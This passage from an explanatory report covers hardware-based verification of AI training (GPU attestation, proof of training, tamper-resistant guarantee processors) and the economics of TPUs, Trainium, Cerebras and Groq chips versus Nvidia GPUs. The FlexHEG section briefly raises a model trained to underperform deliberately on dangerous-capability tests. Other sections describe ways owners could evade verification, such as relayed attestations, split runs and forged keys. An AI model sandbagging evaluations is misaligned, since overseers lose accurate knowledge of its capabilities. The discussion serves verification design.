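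Leading models train on thousands of chips, so a signed report from one GPU is of limited use. Protection for work on several GPUs already existed in April 2026, when Ansari described it as a feature of some future generation.

| Nvidia generation | Largest protected group | How the protection works |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs in one server | One customer gets all the GPUs, and the links between them count as private |
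| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | The GPUs encrypt the traffic between them |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack | One protected domain covers the whole rack |

Nvidia made the eight-GPU mode for Hopper generally available through a software release, so owners of those older servers didn't need new chips. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin chips are in full production. VentureBeat calls the Vera Rubin rack the first to extend this protection across CPUs, GPUs and the links between them.

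Independent tests confirm part of this. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, divided a server of eight B300s into protected groups. Two GPUs worked together with full functionality, and two such pairs ran side by side with neither pair's chips visible to the other. Groups of four started up correctly, but a software problem kept Yin and Wang from running computations on them, and a bug stopped the test of all eight. A month later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, reported running both inference and training on eight protected B200s.

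One test compared the same server with protected mode on and off. Well-configured inference ran about 1 to 3% slower with it on. Training with 16-bit numbers took roughly 10 to 13% longer, because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged, and training with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. At the 16-bit rate, a 100-day training run would last 110 to 113 days. A developer in a race would notice that delay, but it is far smaller than the penalties from the bandwidth limits discussed earlier.

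Poor configuration reduces speed much more. Asad and Grunseid measured inference losses of 30 to 40% with standard software, and Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27% on the B300. Arithmetic on the GPU ran at almost exactly its normal speed. The delay came mostly from the encrypted link between the GPU and the main processor, where transfers that normally run in parallel have to run one at a time. In one test, changing a single scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

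Work that spans several servers is less well covered. Protected mode on the B200 blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data for a GPU in another server has to pass through both servers' main processors, over encrypted links that carry about 10 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two GPUs in the same protected group, about 50 times as much. Neither paper measures how this detour affects a large training run.

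Even with 72-GPU racks, the problem returns at larger scales, because the 29,000-chip training run from the earlier example would fill about 400 of them. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk on how the company attests many machines together and which problems remain. Makers implement the standards inconsistently, and the industry has no agreed rules on what a valid attestation must contain. Proving that separate components belong to one system is also difficult. Without that proof, an owner could forward a verifier's challenge to a genuine protected machine elsewhere and present its answer as that of the machine doing the work.

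Yin and Wang found a related gap inside the B300 server. The customer can verify the GPUs, the protected virtual machine and the reported state of the links, but not the software that sets up the switches between the GPUs or the tables used to route GPU traffic. The data centre controls both, so a regulator who suspects the data centre would want signed evidence about them as well.

Nvidia is extending protected mode to the companies that are the main focus of governance proposals. In October 2026 it introduced a version that lets leading developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies and other businesses, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Developers have a strong reason to adopt it, since a stolen model can't be recalled. Much of the equipment for attestation could therefore reach data centres before any law requires it.

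Nvidia's methods cover only Nvidia's chips. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios rack as an alternative, and Google announced in November 2025 that its Private AI Compute service would process users' data on TPUs inside protected environments. A regulator who wanted evidence from all three companies' chips would need to understand each company's reports and keep a list of approved software for each.

### Re-running samples of a training record

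An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Proof of training relies less on the chip, but the inspector needs computing time to check it. The idea comes from Proof-of-Learning, a method by Jia and colleagues. Ansari summarises the method and an adaptation for regulators by the researcher Yonadav Shavit.

During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which examples the model saw, in what order. A hash of each snapshot goes into a log that the inspector can trust. Later, the inspector picks a random stretch of training, loads the snapshot from the start of that stretch, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the snapshot from the end.

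The hashes commit the developer to a record before it knows which parts the inspector will test. They also need little storage. A snapshot of DeepSeek-R1's weights takes about 1.3 terabytes, so 1,000 snapshots would fill 1.3 petabytes of the developer's storage. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take 32 kilobytes.

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 equal segments and falsifies 20 of them, or 2%, to hide the use of forbidden data. The inspector re-runs 100 segments chosen at random. Each has a 98% chance of being honest, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

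1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

(This treats the choices as independent. If the inspector never picks the same segment twice, the figure rises to 88%.)

The more segments a developer falsifies, the fewer need to be re-run to catch the lie. If 200 of the segments were false, re-running 20 would expose the developer with a probability of about 99%. If only one were false, re-running 100 would miss it nine times out of ten.

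Re-running 100 of 1,000 segments takes a tenth of the original computation. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the EU's threshold for a whole model. The inspector would need about 2,900 chips for 100 days. Checking 20 segments would take a fifth as much computation. Smaller segments would reduce the computation needed for each test, but the developer would have to store more snapshots.

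The inspector also has to see the model and the training data, which a developer or a government may refuse to hand over. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could make this unnecessary, because it lets one side prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale and suggested that the two sides do the re-running on a neutral cluster they both trust. The United States and China could find it as hard to agree on who builds and guards that cluster as to agree on the rules.

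The inspector must tolerate small discrepancies, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. If the tolerance is too generous, a cheat may be able to construct a false record that passes, and if it is too strict, honest developers will fail.

Inspectors can't use the record of one training run, however perfect, to detect another that the developer never declared. In Shavit's version, each chip's firmware therefore saves and hashes the weights, and inspectors check that the logs from a sample of chips fit the declared runs. If 1,000 of 29,000 chips had worked on a secret model, a random check of 100 would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. But this depends on the firmware, so proof of training at this scale again needs chips that resist tampering by their owners.

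Splitting a run into pieces is another way to hide it. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. A signed record could expose this if every job had to declare its starting weights. An inspector can regenerate a new model's random starting weights from a recorded seed, but the second piece of a divided run starts from weights produced by earlier training.

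Ansari rates the method as needing research and development. Shavit himself left to future work the design of protocols that are both efficient and provably secure.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design, FlexHEG, that would combine these functions. It puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

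If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases its secrets, including the key that signs its records. The owner could then no longer produce valid certificates. Optionally, the circuit could destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The design keeps this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Guarantee processors in different enclosures could exchange signed messages and combine their records. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without disclosing the exact figure. The developer could also prove facts about the data and training methods used, the model's results on a standard test, and the conditions under which the model runs.

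They could also support a negative claim, such as that a group of chips has never trained a model above a compute limit. If the guarantee processors in a data centre have counted 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and signed records assign 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to permitted inference, only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unexplained, which isn't enough for a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips. The method works only if no computation counts towards two jobs, since the developer could otherwise hide secret training by counting permitted work twice. It also doesn't cover other chips that the developer may own.

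One application addresses the fear of depending on a foreign supplier. A developer could encrypt a model so that only named FlexHEG devices can run it. If Brazil's government owned those devices, it could use the model privately and the developer couldn't withdraw it, but Brazil couldn't copy the model or remove its safeguards. Brazil's independence would still depend largely on the devices' settings. The proposal also suggests that chips could stop working unless their owners regularly install a firmware update, perhaps every three months. Whoever signed the updates could then stop the chips by withholding one.

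James Petrie and three colleagues, who wrote the proposal, say they are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Ansari reports that they think reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. They think the original vision of devices that check compliance fully automatically is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty.

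A guarantee processor could prove that a model scored below some limit on a test for dangerous skills, but the developer might have trained the model to do badly on purpose, and no enclosure would prevent that. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices could plausibly help verify that no such training took place, but they think this would be very difficult to do without exposing private details.

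Speed is another open question, because all the chip's traffic passes through the guarantee processor. The processor would have to keep up with links like the one Yin and Wang measured at 510 GB/s. Ansari found no published analysis of how much this would reduce performance. Putting a whole group of chips in one enclosure would help, since traffic within the group would not have to leave the enclosure.

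Engineers have already built some of the parts separately. When Petrie and colleagues published their overview in April 2025, they were still waiting for Nvidia to protect work on several GPUs at once. Nvidia's racks now do this across 72 GPUs. Amodo's bandwidth limiter does one of the jobs that Petrie and colleagues would give to a guarantee processor. They recommend open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the processor, so that rival governments could inspect the same plans. Nvidia's protected mode chiefly lacks an enclosure that can withstand tampering by the owner.

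### Owners with physical access

A chip's owner can take it to a laboratory and attack it physically, whereas a cloud customer has to attack it over a network. RAND's study of hardware-enabled mechanisms, as quoted by Ansari, found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia had built those features to separate customers who share a machine.

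Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for software mistakes. Signed firmware and verified start-up are a reasonable defence against that. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware, for example by measuring a chip's power use to infer its secrets or by disturbing it at a critical moment. A state may have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits.

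The boundaries between these groups are less firm than they look. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An owner with such keys can forge attestations. An attack that once required a specialist laboratory may now be within reach of an ordinary company. Manufacturers of trusted execution environments generally don't promise to prevent sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable when a bank rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but inadequate when the owner under inspection has physical access to the hardware.

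Protection against such attacks takes up space on the chip. Ansari thinks Petrie's allowance of 40,000 transistors for each embedded security block is tight once designers add defences against power measurement and deliberately induced faults. A single enclosure is easier to protect because designers can devote all their security resources to one boundary, but a successful attack on that boundary exposes everything inside.

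Ansari proposes giving up on a tamper-proof chip. Altering chips one at a time is slow and expensive even for a state, so for companies and non-state groups it may be enough to make cheating cost more than complying. For states, Ansari would settle for tamper evidence, meaning marks that an inspector can find later. CNAS would also settle for this at first. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites through inspections, cameras and accounts of nuclear material, but cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

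Random checks make tamper evidence fairly effective. If a government had opened 5% of its enclosures, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one broken seal. To train a leading model in secret, the government would have to open thousands. The seal must also cover every component whose signature inspectors rely on, because an intact seal on the GPU proves very little if the owner can forge evidence by attacking the server's main processor.

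This standard suits a treaty better than it suits export controls. A treaty can oblige governments to admit inspectors, but no American inspector will examine a smuggled GPU in Shenzhen, and its owner won't care about a broken seal. For export controls to work against smugglers, the hardware has to resist tampering, or at least make it too expensive to be worthwhile.

Even under a treaty, inspections could come too late. The 100-day training run from the earlier example would be over before an annual inspection, and the government could keep a copy of the finished model regardless of what the inspectors found. Inspectors would have to come every few weeks, or the enclosures would have to report regularly so that inspectors could come sooner if many of them stopped reporting.

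Of the attacks a state could make, Ansari worries most about one that takes place before the chip has an owner. Someone at the design firm, the factory or the packaging plant could add a hidden weakness to an entire production run without breaking any seal. Open designs help only if the finished chips match them, which inspectors can test by cutting up samples and comparing the circuits with the plans. If only 5% of the chips had the weakness, inspectors would again need about 60 samples for a 95% chance of including one of them. At $35,000 per GPU, that would destroy $2.1 million worth of chips, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the weakness.

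## What specialised accelerators cost compared with GPUs

A governance feature only affects the chips that companies buy, and the biggest buyers no longer rely on GPUs alone. Google and Amazon run much of their AI on accelerators they designed themselves, OpenAI has announced its own, and Anthropic has agreed to use a million of Google's. A specialised chip makes financial sense if running work on it saves enough money to cover the cost of designing it, writing software for it and waiting for it to arrive.

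### Where specialisation saves money

A GPU must be able to run almost any program, so some of its circuits are used only to work out which instruction comes next and where its data is while the program runs. An accelerator for AI models repeats a few kinds of calculation, so its designers can leave out much of this control circuitry and use more of the silicon for arithmetic. A compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip, plans the work in advance instead.

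Fetching a number from memory typically takes much more energy than multiplying it. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how Google's TPUs reduce fetching with a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-and-add circuits. The chip loads a block of the model's weights into the grid and leaves them there. Input numbers enter at one edge and move from cell to cell. Each cell multiplies the input by its own weight, adds the result to a running total and passes the total to the next cell. In recent TPUs the grid measures 256 by 256, so it performs 65,536 of these steps per clock cycle, and each input number is used in 256 multiplications after a single fetch.

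Designers can also save by using shorter numbers. An 8-bit multiplier needs roughly a quarter of the area of a 16-bit one, and 8-bit numbers take half as long to move. This used to be a good reason to avoid GPUs, but Nvidia's current GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has circuits for 8-bit numbers but not 4-bit ones.

The largest saving from specialised accelerators may come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin rather than from better circuit design. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to April and direct costs of $20.5 billion for what it sold, a gross margin of 75%. If the same average applied to a $30,000 GPU, Nvidia would spend about $7,500 to produce it. A company that designed an equally good chip and paid its suppliers twice that amount would halve its purchase cost to $15,000 per chip.

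Few companies avoid paying suppliers' margins altogether. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which earns a high margin on them. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), this margin is still much lower than Nvidia's, partly because Nvidia takes a margin on the whole system, including the main processors, network equipment and cables.

### Cost per unit of useful work

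A cheap chip can still be expensive to use, so the fair comparison is:

cost per unit of work = (purchase + power + building + finance) ÷ work delivered

All costs cover the same period as the work delivered. The purchase cost includes a share of the server and network, the building cost includes cooling, and the finance cost is the interest or return that lenders and investors expect. For training, the work delivered is the FLOP that actually go into the model, and for inference it is the number of tokens the chip handles at acceptable speed and quality.

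Buyers can't tell from a data sheet how much work a chip will do. Makers calculate peak speed from the highest clock rate a chip can reach, even briefly, but a chip doing real work usually can't get enough power to sustain that rate. Patel and colleagues report that even in tests designed to show chips at their best, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs reached about 80% of their advertised peak, its Blackwell GPUs between 70% and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%. In a real training run, chips also wait for memory and for one another, and a GPU typically delivers about 30% of its peak.

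A chip with a lower peak can therefore be the better buy. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood TPU, at Google's own costs, would match an Nvidia GB300 GPU on cost per useful FLOP if the TPU ran at only 15% of its peak and the GPU at 30%. They think Google's engineers could reach 40%, at which each useful FLOP would cost about 62% less than on the GB300, because 15 ÷ 40 is just under 0.38. Anthropic pays Google a margin on the TPUs it rents, so its break-even is higher, at 19%, and it would save about 52% at 40% utilisation. The 40% is an assumption. At the usual 30%, Anthropic would save 37%.

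TPUs fall short of their peak speed when a matrix is narrower than the grid, because the compiler fills the gap with zeros and the cells that multiply them do no useful work. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, uses blocks 128 numbers wide in Meta's Llama 3 8B, so its main multiplications can reach at most 50% of peak speed on a 256-wide grid. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses blocks 64 wide, which lowers the limit to 25%. GPUs multiply in much smaller tiles, so they lose almost no speed on these shapes.

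US export controls also score chips by theoretical peak speed, so two chips with the same score can do quite different amounts of work.

### How many chips repay the design

A company pays most of the cost of designing a chip before it has a single one to use. The bill covers engineers, design software, licensed circuit blocks, the masks from which a factory prints the chip, and test chips that may reveal a mistake and send the engineers back to work. This one-time design cost is the same for a thousand chips as for a million. The basic rule is:

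break-even number of chips = one-time design cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose the design costs $500 million, and each finished chip costs $18,000 and does the work of a $30,000 GPU. The saving is $12,000 per chip, so the company breaks even at about 42,000 chips. (These figures are only illustrations, since companies rarely publish their design costs.)

The trouble is that GPUs improve while the engineers are working. If GPUs become 1.5 times as cost-effective in that time, $20,000 buys as much GPU work as $30,000 did at the start. The saving falls to $2,000, and the company now needs 250,000 chips:

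| Improvement in GPUs during the design | Cost of the same work on GPUs | Saving per chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $12,000 | 42,000 |
| 1.36 times | $22,100 | $4,100 | 121,000 |
| 1.5 times | $20,000 | $2,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 times | $15,000 | A loss of $3,000 | Never |

If GPUs improve 1.5-fold a year, the second row corresponds to a chip that takes nine months to design and the third to one that takes a year. The extra three months double the number of chips the company has to use.

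Delay is a problem even for experienced designers. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's sixth-generation TPU came close to the H100's speed two years after the H100, and Ironwood became generally available a year after Blackwell.

Software is another one-time cost. If it took $100 million to make the company's models run well on the new chip, the break-even number in the first row would rise to 50,000 chips. A narrower resale market would reduce the saving per chip. If a GPU eventually resold for $6,000 more than the specialised chip, the saving would be halved and the break-even number, excluding the software cost, would double to about 83,000.

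For the largest buyers, the design cost hardly matters, because $500 million spread over a million chips comes to $500 each. Their main risk is that the saving over GPUs disappears. They also have to pay for a new design every time they want a better chip, so each generation has to break even on its own. A smaller company can instead rent an accelerator that another company designed, at a price that includes the designer's margin.

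### Google's TPU

The best public evidence is about Google's Ironwood chip. In their November 2025 cost model, Patel and colleagues estimated that, with all costs included, Google pays about 44% less for an Ironwood than it would for an Nvidia GB200 GPU, and that Ironwood has about 10% less peak speed and memory bandwidth. Outside customers who rent from Google save at most 30% per hour.

Anthropic's order for one million Ironwoods is the largest test of those numbers. Broadcom sells 400,000 of them directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Anthropic rents the other 600,000 from Google for an estimated $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. The rental price includes power, buildings and upkeep, and at the $1.60 an hour that Patel and colleagues estimate, it pays for about five years of continuous use.

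All of this came from a model. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues, who work for the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, published the first outside measurements of Ironwood answering questions. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit numbers on Ironwood and on two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs:

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
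| Cost per million tokens, at a typical response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that last test | 5.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

At the slowest speed, Ironwood handled 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Its speed accounts for very little of this, because it was only about 5% faster than either GPU. The rest came from a lower cost per hour. The published ratios imply about $1.21 an hour for a customer who buys an Ironwood and $1.73 for a B200. Dividing by the tokens each chip handles in an hour gives:

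- Ironwood: $1.21 ÷ 33.7 million tokens = 3.6 cents per million
- B200: $1.73 ÷ 32.1 million tokens = 5.4 cents per million

At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood seems to have been about 14% slower than the B200, but it was still 19% cheaper per token. This suggests that TPUs are cheaper mainly because buyers pay less for them, and only secondarily because the design is more efficient. Nvidia could close much of the gap by lowering its prices.

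The ranking also depends on whose costs an analyst counts. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* explains that Google's own cost, $1.03 an hour, excludes the margin that Google charges others. Using Google's own cost raises the advantage over the B200 from 50% to 77%. Both figures are correct, but a company choosing what to buy should use the 50% figure.

SemiAnalysis measured the speeds, but the hourly costs still come from its own cost model, which it sells to investors and chip buyers. The test also favoured TPUs, because Google chose the AI model and engineers had spent hundreds of hours making it run well. The GPUs were limited to 8-bit numbers, and they keep the lead when they use 4-bit ones, at some loss of quality. They also did better in a setup that Google hadn't yet finished for outside customers, in which one group of chips processes users' prompts and another generates the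 answers. Using that setup, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack beat Ironwood by about 30% per dollar at medium response times.

Google has since specialised further by splitting its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Earlier generations used one architecture for both. Each new chip can suit its task better, but Google now has to pay for two designs.

### Amazon's and OpenAI's chips

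The published comparisons for Amazon's Trainium chips come from Amazon. In a letter to shareholders in April 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs. If that means 30% more work per dollar, each unit of work costs 23% less. Amazon says the price-performance of its successor, Trainium3, is 30 to 40% better than Trainium2's. Together, the two claims would give Trainium3 about 1.7 to 1.8 times the price-performance of the GPUs that Trainium2 competed with. If Nvidia's GPUs have improved by as much since then, Trainium3 has no advantage over them, and the letter doesn't compare it with current GPUs.

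Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it reaches full scale. Even $10 billion would pay for twenty chip designs at $500 million each. The forecast comes from a company promoting its own product, but Amazon also uses the chips itself. Jassy says that Bedrock, Amazon's main service for running AI models, does most of its inference on Trainium. By July 2026 Amazon was reporting a chip business worth more than $25 billion a year, although that total includes ordinary processors and network chips. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to using several gigawatts of Trainium over several years.

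In June 2026, OpenAI announced Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom for inference on large language models. OpenAI says early tests show performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art" but gives no figure. Performance per watt also covers only the power part of the cost. Shilov (2026) notes in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the companies disclosed few details.

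OpenAI says its AI models helped engineers design Jalapeño in nine months. That period ends at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, so it excludes manufacturing, testing and installation. If other companies can match this pace, GPUs will have less time to improve before the new chips are ready. Specialised chips will then keep more of their cost advantage, and more companies will find a design worth paying for.

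### Cerebras and the price of speed

The Ironwood test also shows that faster answers cost more. A million tokens cost 3.6 cents at 20 tokens per second for each user and 18.1 cents at 100, five times as much. To produce a user's next token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. One reading can serve many users at once, which lowers the cost per token, but each user then waits longer.

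Cerebras sells hardware to customers who want fast responses. It makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips, and puts a large amount of fast memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras hardware through 2028 to get faster responses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the deal at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with it. *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) reports that Cerebras' stock-market filing in April valued the agreement at $20 billion for the same 750 megawatts. The two companies also plan to design future models to suit the hardware, according to Converge Digest.

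There doesn't seem to be any independent comparison of Cerebras and GPUs on cost per token, but Cerebras's gross margin gives some indication of its costs. The margin was 45% in the first quarter of 2026, by Converge Digest's figures, and 20% in the third, well below the forecast of 35.7%, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). An accounting charge for share warrants that Cerebras gave to customers may explain part of the fall. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%. Most of what customers pay Cerebras for speed therefore covers the high cost of building and running the hardware, leaving little profit that competition could remove.

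Customers also seem to prefer renting. In the third quarter, Cerebras' cloud and service revenue rose 265% from a year earlier to $142 million, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). When customers rent, Cerebras bears the risk of not finding a buyer for an unusual machine later. Burke found that two organisations in the United Arab Emirates supplied 86% of the company's revenue in 2025. The customer base has broadened since then, and a deal with Microsoft helped lift the shares by 17% in November, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026).

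### Groq's chip beside Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia has itself paid a great deal for a specialised design from Groq, a start-up founded in 2016. Groq's inference chip keeps the model's weights in SRAM, a fast but bulky memory on the processor itself. On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and that its chief executive and team would join Nvidia. The licence was non-exclusive, and Groq kept its cloud business. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) cites a CNBC report that put the price at $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's earlier valuation.

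Nvidia's annual report gives a smaller total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion to be paid within a year. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of this as the value of the developed technology. It recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that accountants can't assign to a particular asset. Presumably Nvidia was paying mostly to get the engineers and to save the years it would have needed to catch up.

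In March 2026 Nvidia presented the Groq 3 as a co-processor for its Rubin GPUs (Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* describes the launch). Nvidia pairs them because the Groq 3 reads its memory faster than a GPU does but has much less of it. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so a model with 2 trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 16 racks just to hold the weights. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs has about 20,700 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than 160 times as much.

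Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs read the prompt, and the Groq chips write the whole answer.
- For every token of the answer, the GPUs handle attention, which needs the most memory in a long conversation, and the Groq chips do the other large multiplications.
- The Groq chips run a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and a large model on the GPUs checks the guesses and keeps the correct ones.

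The Groq chips are an extreme case of leaving control to the compiler, which schedules every calculation and every transfer between chips to the exact clock cycle before the work begins. The chips therefore need no arbitration for access to links.

The speed of specialised accelerators is well established, but their economics are less clear. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. At that rate a 5,000-token answer takes 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Nvidia claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for very large models when Groq racks work with Rubin GPUs, but that measure excludes the price of the extra racks. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, thinks such mixed systems could become standard, and says the larger test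 will be their running costs at full scale and how busy customers can keep them.

By August the Groq 3 was in full production, with Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as the first customers, according to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*. Groq is now installing Groq 3 racks alongside Rubin GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD also wants its GPUs to work alongside chips from Taalas, a start-up it is buying that builds a single model into each chip.

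Pairing a specialised chip with a GPU changes the break-even calculation, because the chip needs to be better only at its own part of the job, whereas a chip that replaces a GPU has to be cheaper across everything the owner wants to run. Pairing also suits Nvidia commercially, because a customer who wants Groq's speed for the largest models still buys the GPUs.

### The case for GPUs

GPUs are easier to keep busy because a company can use the same ones to train a model this month, answer questions with it next month and run a weather simulation after that. If an accelerator costs 40% less per hour than a GPU but is busy only 60% as much of the time, because it suits less of the owner's work, the cost per unit of work is the same. GPUs also leave researchers free to choose a model's shape for its quality, while researchers using TPUs have to consider whether each matrix will fill the chip's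 grid of arithmetic units.

GPUs also have a software advantage. Programmers have written a lot of free code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, so a new model usually runs well on them from the start. Ibarra and colleagues say that the developers of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open programs for serving models, focus their launch-day support on Nvidia. A model whose array dimensions suit TPUs takes weeks of tuning to run on them, and one whose dimensions don't suit them first needs new low-level code to match GPU performance. Teams at Meta used TPUs heavily between 2020 and 2023 through PyTorch, the most common framework for AI research, but the software worked poorly and Meta cancelled its contracts.

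This advantage matters least to the companies that buy the most chips. Anthropic has former Google compiler engineers who can write the low-level code, and it runs a small number of its own models on a huge number of chips. Google is also working to make TPUs behave like any other device in PyTorch. In September, Ibarra and colleagues expected that software to be released publicly in October, and they think TPUs will soon run popular open models on the day they are released, too. The advantage will probably matter for longer to a university or small company that tries a different model every week.

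Nvidia is also improving its GPUs quickly. The Energy Mag reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin generation will cut the cost of a token by up to ten times compared with Blackwell. The gain on ordinary work could be much smaller, and SemiAnalysis notes that the early Rubin measurements came from the cloud company CoreWeave and that it had not verified them. But in the earlier example, an improvement of only 1.67 times was enough to wipe out a $12,000 saving. Nvidia can also afford to keep improving its GPUs. It spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, which was less than 8% of its revenue, whereas design makes up 40% of the example company's total cost at its break-even point of 42,000 chips.

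Nvidia can respond to a rival chip by reducing what customers effectively pay, even before it has a better chip of its own. Patel and colleagues estimate that the threat of switching to TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia hardware by November 2025, though OpenAI had not used any TPUs. They think Nvidia prefers investing in its customers to cutting list prices, because price cuts would worry its shareholders. A company that designs a chip to avoid paying Nvidia's margin therefore has to allow for that margin shrinking once the chip is ready.

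Finally, a GPU is easier to sell or borrow against, because more companies could use it. In August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms to raise over $500 billion for computing hardware. Nvidia helped arrange this, so it only partly reflects the lenders' own judgement. Google also supports its customers, by promising to pay a data centre's rent if the cloud company Fluidstack can't. But an owner of unwanted TPUs has fewer options for selling or housing them. Patel and colleagues point out that several of the neoclouds that might otherwise house them, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, have Nvidia as an investor and good reason to stay with its products. Any other buyer would also need engineers who can program TPUs.

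## How long an AI chip stays worth running

Whether a GPU or a specialised accelerator is the better buy also depends on how many years of work the owner gets from it. People who argue about this often mean different things by a chip's life:

- Physical life lasts until the chip breaks and is not worth repairing.
- Accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts.
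- Economic life is the time during which the chip earns more than it costs to run.

Suppose a company buys a GPU, with its share of the server and network, for $30,000. The hardware could work for nine years, and the company's accountants spread the price over six, at $5,000 a year. Customers rent the GPU for 6,132 hours a year (70% of the time), and each of those hours costs the company $0.40 in power and space. The rent starts at $3.00 an hour and falls by 40% a year:

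| Year | Rent per hour | Earned after running costs | Value in the accounts at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $15,900 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $1.80 | $8,600 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $1.08 | $4,200 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $0.65 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $0.39 | A loss of $70 | $5,000 |

The GPU's economic life is four years, because in the fifth it would lose money. The company would then switch off a working machine and write off its remaining book value of $10,000. Four years of rent would have brought in about $30,200 after running costs, leaving almost no profit once the purchase price was subtracted.

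The result depends mostly on how fast the rent falls. If the rent fell by 18% a year instead, it would cover the GPU's running costs for eleven years, and the hardware would probably fail before then.

### How often chips fail

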